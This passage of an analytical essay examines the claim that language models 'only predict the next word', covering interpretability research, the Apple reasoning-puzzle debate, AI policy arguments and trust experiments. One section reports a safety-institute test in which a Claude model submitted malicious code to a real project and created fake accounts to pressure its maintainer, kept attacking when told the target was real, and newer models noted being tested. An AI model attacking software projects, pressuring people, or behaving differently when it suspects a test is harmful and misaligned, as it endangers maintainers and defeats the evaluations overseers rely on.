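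Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began that line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A system can evidently produce one token at a time and still prepare for a token several steps ahead.

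In the same work, researchers found that Claude used two routes at once to add 36 and 59, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. It neither looked up the answer in a table of sums nor used the method children learn at school. But when they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. As a sceptic would have predicted, its explanation was plausible text about arithmetic, not an accurate account of what it had done.

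These are favourable examples. The researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was turning to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. The team was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools already support monitors that Anthropic uses on its products, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. So the researchers best placed to study these systems can refute the claim that a model never looks beyond the next word, but they can't yet say in general what a model is doing.

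### What does a failure show?

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple offered a new reason for doubt in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested "reasoning models", which developers train to write out long working before answering. School mathematics problems may appear in the training data, so the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

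Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Past a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they were well short of their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow slice of reasoning.

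Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His best point was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, on which the models had done worst, pairs of people have to cross a river without certain people meeting, which is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three.

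Lawsen's other objections are weaker. He argued that the models ran out of room to write down their moves, but by his own estimate of ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, and the models were failing at around eight. He also suggested that they stopped early to keep their answers short, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Finally, he reported that models did very well with 15 disks if they could write a program that printed the moves. But he ran too few trials to be sure, and that program is in many textbooks, so a model could have memorized it.

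Lawsen also noted that tiny errors add up, which makes a sudden collapse less mysterious than it looks. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Even if a model is equally good at every move, its success rate can fall to almost zero between five and ten disks. A steady error rate can't be the whole explanation, however, because Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

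In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found some support for each side. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that long answers could not explain failure, but the model still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, however, the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, which showed that the number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty.

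In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison interpreted Apple's paper less dramatically, as a more thorough version of the trick questions that people had long used to expose language models' failings. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for the same collapse on further puzzles. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the errors to limits on how much a model can attend to at once, and recommends handing long exact calculations to other software.

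In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, gave a language model the rule for choosing each one, and had repeated runs vote on the answer. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers declined to say whether this was "thinking", but the result suggests that much depends on whether one is judging a single model or a system built from many runs. Shojaee and colleagues had shown that a single model can't be relied on to carry out a thousand steps unchecked. But the million-step result came about five months after their paper, so it was wrong to conclude from the paper that language models would never manage long tasks.

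### After the first stage of training

Most versions of the slogan describe only the first stage of training. ChatGPT had already gone through later stages when it came out. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to make this as large as possible:

average of *R*(*y*), where *y* is a whole answer written by the model

A model trained to maximize a reward, *R*, still gives probabilities for the next token, but they no longer estimate how an existing text continues. A model rewarded only for writing "eight" after "three plus five equals" will learn to write "eight", no matter how many web pages follow those words with a joke.

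This training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin disagrees with people who think it adds a thin layer to an unchanged predictor. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that refuses some political questions, partly due to filters on the company's servers and partly due to its weights. Because DeepSeek published the weights, other groups have trained away many of the refusals while keeping most of the model's ability to reason. They could presumably also train away a refusal to help with weapons.

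How much ability the later training adds is less clear. Hussain and colleagues note that the first stage still uses the vast majority of the data and computing power. Shojaee and colleagues let ordinary and reasoning models generate the same total amount of text on a set of mathematics problems, and over repeated attempts the two did about equally well. The reasoning models did better only on newer competition problems. Later training may therefore partly bring out abilities that prediction had already produced, which would count against the claim that prediction can't produce them.

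Adding tools to a language model also changes the system. Lin describes PaperQA2, a program in which a language model searches for and reads scientific papers before answering. On difficult questions about the literature, 85.2 per cent of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 73.8 per cent for experts with doctorate-level training, who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Lin recommends that anyone reporting what a model can do also say which tools and settings it had.

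He applies this advice to scientific publishers, with mixed success. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this wording encourages people to see the models as mere text generators. But the association wrote only that models "can" do this, which is true, and the warning does little harm if it leads an author to check a chatbot's claims.

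Chiang had proposed his own test. He wrote that if a model's text were ever good enough to train new models, this should give us more confidence in that text. He predicted that OpenAI would keep ChatGPT's output out of the training data for its next model, as one avoids photocopying a photocopy. Developers now routinely train models on model-written text, though they usually filter it first. One of the models in Apple's study, for example, was trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1.

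### A disproof and an attack

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model can't have copied the answer from the web, because nobody had found it in 80 years.

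If "it only predicts the next word" meant that such systems couldn't do original mathematics, the claim was wrong. That doesn't refute it as a claim about whether they have minds. One success also doesn't show how often a model fails, since a system might disprove a famous conjecture and still lose track of the steps in a children's puzzle.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a July 2026 test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

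A critic could be right that a text predictor can't be dishonest, because dishonesty requires an intention to deceive, but the maintainer would still have had the same malicious code to deal with. Wiener made this point about machines in general in 1960, when he had only imaginary examples to use.

When the institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. The sceptics' distrust of fluent text is valuable here. A model can write a correct sentence about harm because its training rewarded such sentences, even if the sentence has little effect on what it does next. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how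 they would behave if they took the situation to be real.

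## Deflationary claims in politics and lawmaking, 2023–2026

ChatGPT brought language models to lawmakers' attention, and people who thought the models were overrated gave lawmakers opposite advice. Some asked for strict rules because unreliable products were already hurting people. Others wanted as few rules as possible because they thought the worst dangers were imaginary.

### Bender and Hanna's case for rules

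Emily Bender, who co-wrote the parrot paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the best-known case for strict rules. In *The AI Con* (2025), they call artificial intelligence "a con" and "a marketing term". They think companies group a face-matching program, a résumé filter and a chatbot under that term so that the chatbot's fluency makes the other two look intelligent. They would prefer lawmakers to talk about automation and ask what each product automates.

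Their first example of harm is the arrest of Robert Williams. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his two young daughters because a search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence photo to a video frame of a thief. The detectives acknowledged the mistake only when he held the printed frame next to his face. In 2023 a face-matching program led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff over a stolen car. She was eight months pregnant, but the person in the video was not visibly pregnant.

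This is the strongest part of their case, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what machines understand. The police relied too much on a machine, as the Israeli police did when they trusted a machine translation. A law requiring other evidence before an arrest would have helped Williams whether or not a computer can think.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender asked policymakers to rely on independent research into AI's harms, and called the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless". In *Beyond the Hype*, they called for regulations that stop companies and governments using AI on people, and for labour contracts that leave workers in control. Their model was the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. The writers feared that studios would have chatbots produce scripts and then pay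 writers the lower rate for rewriting them.

Bender and Hanna say that AI can't do people's jobs but threatens their careers. The two claims are compatible, since an employer may accept worse work if it costs much less. But they also assure readers that AI "is not going to take your job". A union that believed this would bargain hard over who corrects the machine's mistakes, but might not prepare for a machine that makes few. Their article in Scientific American also denied that language models can reason at all. After the mathematical results of 2026, that is hard to defend as a claim about what the models can't do. The argument about Williams still holds, since it doesn't depend on that claim.

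### The same doubts in the White House

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

Sacks wrote that the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave the others behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. The models needed a lot of prompting and checking, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He concluded that predictions of catastrophic job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

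Sacks praised AI's "strong improvement" rather than calling it autocomplete, and he admitted that the situation could change. He relied on a testable prediction that if a model can improve itself quickly, its owner should pull away from the competition, which nobody had done by August 2025. He also argued that competition keeps any one company or government from controlling the technology, which many people who worry about AI also want.

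The evidence was weaker than he made it sound. The companies may be evenly matched because no rapid take-off is coming or because it hasn't started yet. Competition can prevent a monopoly and still allow accidents, and five companies racing each other may take more risks than one with a comfortable lead. A machine can also do harm without choosing its own objective, as in Wiener's bottle factory example.

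The statement didn't name any law that Sacks opposed, but he drew political conclusions elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. According to Fortune (2026), he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance. Bender and Hanna also attribute beliefs about AI to the influence of rich people, who they think profit from making it look powerful, but neither explanation establishes whether the beliefs are true.

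Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, also used the critics' word, writing on Twitter that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction" and was now "effectively proven wrong". He was reacting partly to AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, and that Krishnan was angry when one of its creators moved the date back. Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, shared some of his annoyance. But a later predicted date is a poor reason to go without rules, since they might be needed by then.

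Sacks's argument probably did not produce the administration's policy. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, more than two weeks before he wrote about the state of the race. He may have already held the belief by then, but the administration also wanted to beat China and help American companies, and either aim would have been reason enough to avoid regulation.

### "AI as normal technology"

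Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer lawmakers a more careful argument. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took a long time. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan gives the timescale as "over decades".

They expect delays at four stages. Researchers have to develop an ability, companies have to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better models speed up only some of these stages. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

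In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are not AI sceptics and that their argument would hold "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They were puzzled that interest in their essay of the same name had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. Readers had apparently taken "normal" to mean that progress was stalling. They admitted that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, though they doubted it would have got their point across.

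A review on the legal site Jotwell praises the phrase "AI as Normal Technology" as "bumper-sticker-worthy" but predicts that people will misinterpret it. The review also notes that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes. An official who opposed a deepfake law because AI is a normal technology would therefore be citing the title for a position the essay doesn't support.

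Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and in May 2026 they made a separate argument about misuse in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the economy but thought AI's unforeseen abilities could justify "extraordinary" measures, such as forbidding companies to release a model.

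They reply that dangerous abilities would spread despite such a ban. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would have to control more and more of what people may publish, and one discovery that made training cheap could undo the effort. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. That means helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, and checking orders for synthetic DNA so that criminals can't easily buy the ingredients of a disease.

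The history of computer security supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do, have made good use of them. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before defenders caught up.

The plan's weak point is its reliance on government. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and the two concede that the US federal government is bad at all three. They had seen no concrete federal action even on proposals that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Politicians may accept their case against restricting companies but never fund the defences, leaving the public without either safeguard.

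Resilience also works better against criminals than against an AI system its owners can't control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling an AI system without getting it to share human aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July 2026 is some evidence against that view, though they could fairly reply that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards.

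Narayanan and Kapoor had also judged the field "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Google DeepMind, however, had reported no significant speed-up in October. Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis can still hold if progress is faster, because it concerns adoption, but there would be less time to build the defences they recommend.

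### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

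Hanna and Bender went further and accused the companies of doing it on purpose. In Scientific American they wrote that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In *The AI Con* they call talk of *p(doom)*, a person's estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone, a "ruse" that keeps the public in awe of the companies and too distracted to notice daily harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly holds that people who promote AI and people who fear it will cause extinction both reinforce the image of a supremely capable machine.

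The charge is plausible because officials have limited time, and discussing runaway superintelligence leaves them less of it for problems such as wrongful arrests. A company may also prefer a debate about future systems to a lawsuit about its current ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the charge step by step and finds its causal claims weak. Critics say that fear of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more such systems then made people afraid. Even if the fear brought in money, it wouldn't follow that this led anyone to neglect present harms. The paper takes more seriously the version of the charge in which executives warn of disaster while asking to regulate themselves.

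Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of the charge in three online experiments from February to June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

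Participants then rated whether AI could cause various dangers, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious it would be. If worrying about catastrophe crowds out other worries, people who had read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after headlines about existential risk | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
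| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Only the first result falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. It goes against the charge, since reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. The sixth result supports the charge but just misses the threshold. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such findings, and the drop did not reappear among its 4,800 new participants.

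In the first study, the headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 on the five-point scale. Yet every group, including the one that saw these headlines, still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about Congress. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a senator who schedules a hearing on one has one fewer slot for the other. The participants answered just after reading, so the studies can't show what months of such coverage would do. By 2024 the control group had probably read plenty about AI doom in the news already, so the comparison measures only the effect of reading five more items.

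*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes much the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to count something scarce, such as hours of hearings or grants, and estimate how officials would otherwise have used it.

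### The left and "spicy autocomplete"

In early 2026, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans accused the American left of excluding itself from the debate about AI. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, he quotes versions of the claim that chatbots merely predict or rearrange words from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Bender. He writes that her argument was about the meaning of "understanding", but that the people who repeat it think it is about what the machines can do.

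He compares them to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but judging whether it matters requires knowing how the gas absorbs heat. He thinks "it predicts the next word" misleads people in the same way.

Kagan-Kans's best evidence is a prediction in N+1 in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5", would stall and that the AI bubble would burst. Within weeks, companies released three models that, in his judgement, made AI capable of changing daily life. He thinks such beliefs lead the left to wait when it should be making demands, because someone who expects a technology to collapse by itself has little reason to draft laws for it.

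He is less convincing about the consequences. He shows what magazines printed, but not that the left lost any vote or law because of it. He reports that 44 per cent of Republican political consultants use AI daily for work, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic ones, but this gap concerns how people run campaigns and may have several causes. The exceptions he names are also the people with power. Bernie Sanders was demanding that Congress pay attention to AI, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, was running for Congress on a promise to regulate it. Bores told him that voters brought up their worries about what AI could do.

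*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* replies that Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often blocked data centres, and that laws to restrain AI have won majorities in New York, Colorado and California. It credits much of this to criticism from the left, including the writers' strike and California's No Robo Bosses Act, a bill to limit automated management. It suggests that people who call the left ignorant really want to change the subject.

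The reply is right that someone can think little of chatbots and still fight the companies that sell them. But left-wing arguments didn't necessarily cause the public's worry, and the essay itself attributes some of it to AI executives, who keep announcing that they will automate everyone's job. Campaigns also don't always produce laws, and California's governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025.

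Catherine Bracy is involved in the campaigns through her organisation, TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than forty groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans, although she thinks that for political purposes it "doesn't really matter" whether AGI is close. She argues that AI is already changing people's lives, and that campaigners can't tell a moving story about a technology they have dismissed as unimportant. She also blames progressive groups' lack of money compared with their rivals, and their habit of talking about "algorithmic bias" when parents want to know what chatbots are doing to their children.

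In her account, the slogan is one of several handicaps, which seems more likely than Kagan-Kans's version. The slogan need not be a handicap at all, since a campaigner could tell parents that a chatbot just predicts words and that this is why their child shouldn't confide in it.

### Why safety debates might need sceptics

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who studies AI's failures, thinks sceptics have too little influence. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025), he describes AGI conferences where people apologise before expressing any doubt. He believes fear of extinction has persuaded lawmakers and journalists more than sober criticism has, because decades of science fiction prepared them for it.

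Salvaggio worries mainly about trust. If experts keep saying that AI is six to ten years from surpassing humanity, officials may assume that today's version is good enough to use in places where it isn't. When a system produces something false, he prefers to call it a failed calculation rather than a deceptive machine, because making it sound broken instead of cunning gives users a reason to rely on it less.

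This is a reasonable hypothesis about overreliance, though his evidence is his own experience of conferences rather than measurements. His view of the technology has held up less well. He suggested that many apparent advances were changes of presentation designed to win users' trust, but such changes can't explain the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Safety debates can still benefit from people who ask for evidence, as long as they change their minds when they get it.

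An anecdote from Washington supports his fear about inflated beliefs. In 2025 DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, was dismissing large numbers of federal employees. A co-writer of another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute had earlier asked someone close to the project whether losing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

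The essay warns against blaming the cuts on such beliefs alone, and one remark can't show how the project made its decisions. But the remark is a rare record of someone close to a government programme using a claim about AI to dismiss a safety concern, and the claim was inflationary. The resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan advocate would depend on the kind of public expertise this person considered dispensable.

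### Hearings, reports and bills

A politician who repeats a claim about AI may have been persuaded by it, or may have found it a convenient reason for a decision already made. A draft law that changed after its drafters heard the claim, with no better explanation for the change, would help distinguish the two. No one has produced such a case for a deflationary claim in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the available evidence is a record of what people said.

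*The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, opens with a meeting of experts in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, began it by asking everyone for their p(doom) and "p(hope)". The estimates of doom reportedly ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say such numbers come from fantasy, not data. A range that wide does suggest that the experts had no shared way of calculating them, but it doesn't show that zero is the right estimate.

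The scene is weaker evidence of distraction than they imply. The meeting's announced topic was "doomsday scenarios", and it was the eighth of nine that Schumer held, with others on jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Congress also acted on one of the harms the book describes, the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Talk of extinction didn't prevent that law, though it may have delayed or displaced other laws.

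At an earlier Senate hearing, in May 2023, witnesses with very different opinions of AI wanted similar laws. Altman told the senators that the technology could go "quite wrong". Marcus, who thought language models had no real model of the world, asked for safety reviews before release, like those for new medicines. He wanted controls partly because he thought the systems were unreliable.

In February 2024 a UK House of Lords committee reported on its inquiry into language models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. But it added that catastrophe could not be ruled out, noted the lack of early-warning signs, and still recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk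 models.

The debate over the European Union's AI Act came closest to a direct contest. The first draft, from 2021, mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on the makers of general-purpose models as well. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing that the law should govern how people use AI and that codes of conduct were enough for the models themselves.

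Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar argument, that risks arise when people put AI to use. But the three governments also had young AI companies to protect, which gave them a motive regardless of what they thought the models could do. The final Act of 2024 kept the rules on uses and added duties for makers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

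By September 2026, the boldest AI bill in Congress came from the left and was based on the assumption that AI is powerful. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced development. The bill has not become law. As the headline suggests, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objected that the bill's description already fits systems people use now. Opponents can make that objection without calling superintelligence a fantasy.

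## How descriptions of AI change people's trust and use

Salvaggio expects people to rely on AI less if they hear it described as broken instead of cunning. Researchers can test this directly by describing the same system differently to different groups of people. Politics is a poor test because lawmakers hear many claims at once and have other reasons for their votes.

A description that lowers trust improves people's judgement only if it leads them to reject more of a system's wrong answers but not more of its right ones. Most of the experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured how people felt about a system and not whether they would follow its advice.

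### A toddler or a trained professional

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 140 Americans plan a holiday by typing to what they thought was a chatbot but was really a customer-support worker. Some participants read that the chatbot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, others that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive, and a control group read no comparison. The worker didn't know which description each participant had read. In a separate study, 80 people read one of the descriptions and said how keen they were to try the system, without using it.

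| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the conversation | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying it (separate study) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The unflattering descriptions made people less interested in trying the system, but made those who did use it like it more. Khadpe and colleagues think people were comparing the system with what they had expected. Whether the description suggested high or low competence accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in willingness to keep using the system and 34 per cent in interest in trying it. A further study with 120 people and a wider range of descriptions found that nearly all the benefit came from "toddler", which set the lowest expectations.

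If this applies to today's chatbots, "it's just autocomplete" could have two opposite effects. Some people would never try one, while others would try one, get a surprisingly good answer and become more enthusiastic than if they had heard only praise. The hidden workers in the experiment were good at their job, so the enthusiasm was deserved. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pleasantly surprised users would go on to believe a wrong answer.

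### Labels and human-like words

The term used for a system can also change people's impressions of it, though not consistently. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people to each rate one of ten terms for a system that makes decisions. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable in general than a "decision support system" or a "sophisticated statistical model". But the term made no significant difference when they compared the system with humans at thirteen specific tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

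In a second study, 622 people read about a workplace where either a manager or a system with one of six labels made a decision. They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than a system with any other label when the decision was how well an employee had handled phone calls, but trusted it least when the decision was which machine part a worker should check. The study doesn't quite test the effect of saying "just statistics", because "sophisticated" is a compliment.

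The label even affected whether Langer and colleagues could reproduce an earlier finding that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign work. They reproduced it when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four labels, including the original "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager.

Many critics of hype especially worry about human-like language. Emily Bender helped test this worry with Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented sixteen products, paired by type, such as two legal advice systems. Participants saw one product in each pair described in human-like terms, with verbs such as "know" or "decide", and the other described plainly, then chose which they would trust more. About two thirds of the 954 participants answered this question about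 their own use.

Human-like descriptions won 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 per cent. That lead is small enough to be chance, so the study does not clearly show that human-like wording earns trust. Some products, notably personal assistants, did better with human-like descriptions. For drones doing security and rescue-style jobs, plain descriptions won 57 per cent of the choices in the first round of the study, but the second round was almost a tie.

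This is some evidence against the idea that human-like language by itself causes overreliance, but the design made an effect hard to detect. Participants had to pick one product from each pair, and many commented that they distrusted both and chose the one that would do less damage if it failed. The product descriptions were also under 80 words, so they can't show how years of headlines affect people.

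### What people think a chatbot wants

Statements about a chatbot's motives had a clearer effect. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot had no motives, that it cared about users, or that it would try to manipulate them. Each person then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. About half used one based on GPT-3, and the rest used a version of ELIZA. Among people using the same chatbot, only the statement differed.

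| What people heard | GPT-3: trustworthy (1 to 7) | GPT-3: good at mental health advice | ELIZA: trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 |
| It will manipulate you | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 |

"It has no motives" is the closest of these statements to a deflationary claim. People who heard it trusted GPT-3 about half a point less than people who heard that it cared, a modest difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Since everybody heard one of the statements, the experiment can't show whether the deflationary one lowered trust or the one about caring raised it.

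The statements did not detectably change trust in ELIZA, probably because its faults were so obvious that a description could not hide them or make them look much worse. If so, descriptions may matter more as chatbots improve and their mistakes become harder to notice.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of people told that the chatbot cared believed it, as did 79 per cent of those told it was neutral, but only 44 per cent of those warned about manipulation thought it was malicious. People may resist warnings about AI, or they may have judged this chatbot correctly, since nobody had designed it to manipulate them.

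Beliefs about the GPT-3 chatbot, though not about ELIZA, could also be partly self-fulfilling. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who thought the chatbot cared were more positive towards it, and it then became more positive in return. People who thought it was manipulative were more negative towards it, and it became more negative too.

Newer studies have found similar but inconclusive results. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) compared 23 people prompted to think of an AI as having a mind with 23 prompted to think of it as mindless. The first group rated it higher on one of two measures of its potential as a companion, with no real difference on the other. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans found chatbots less likeable and had less confidence in their competence when the chatbots' messages included disclaimers about being an AI. Neither study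 shows that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

### Does it help to explain the mechanism?

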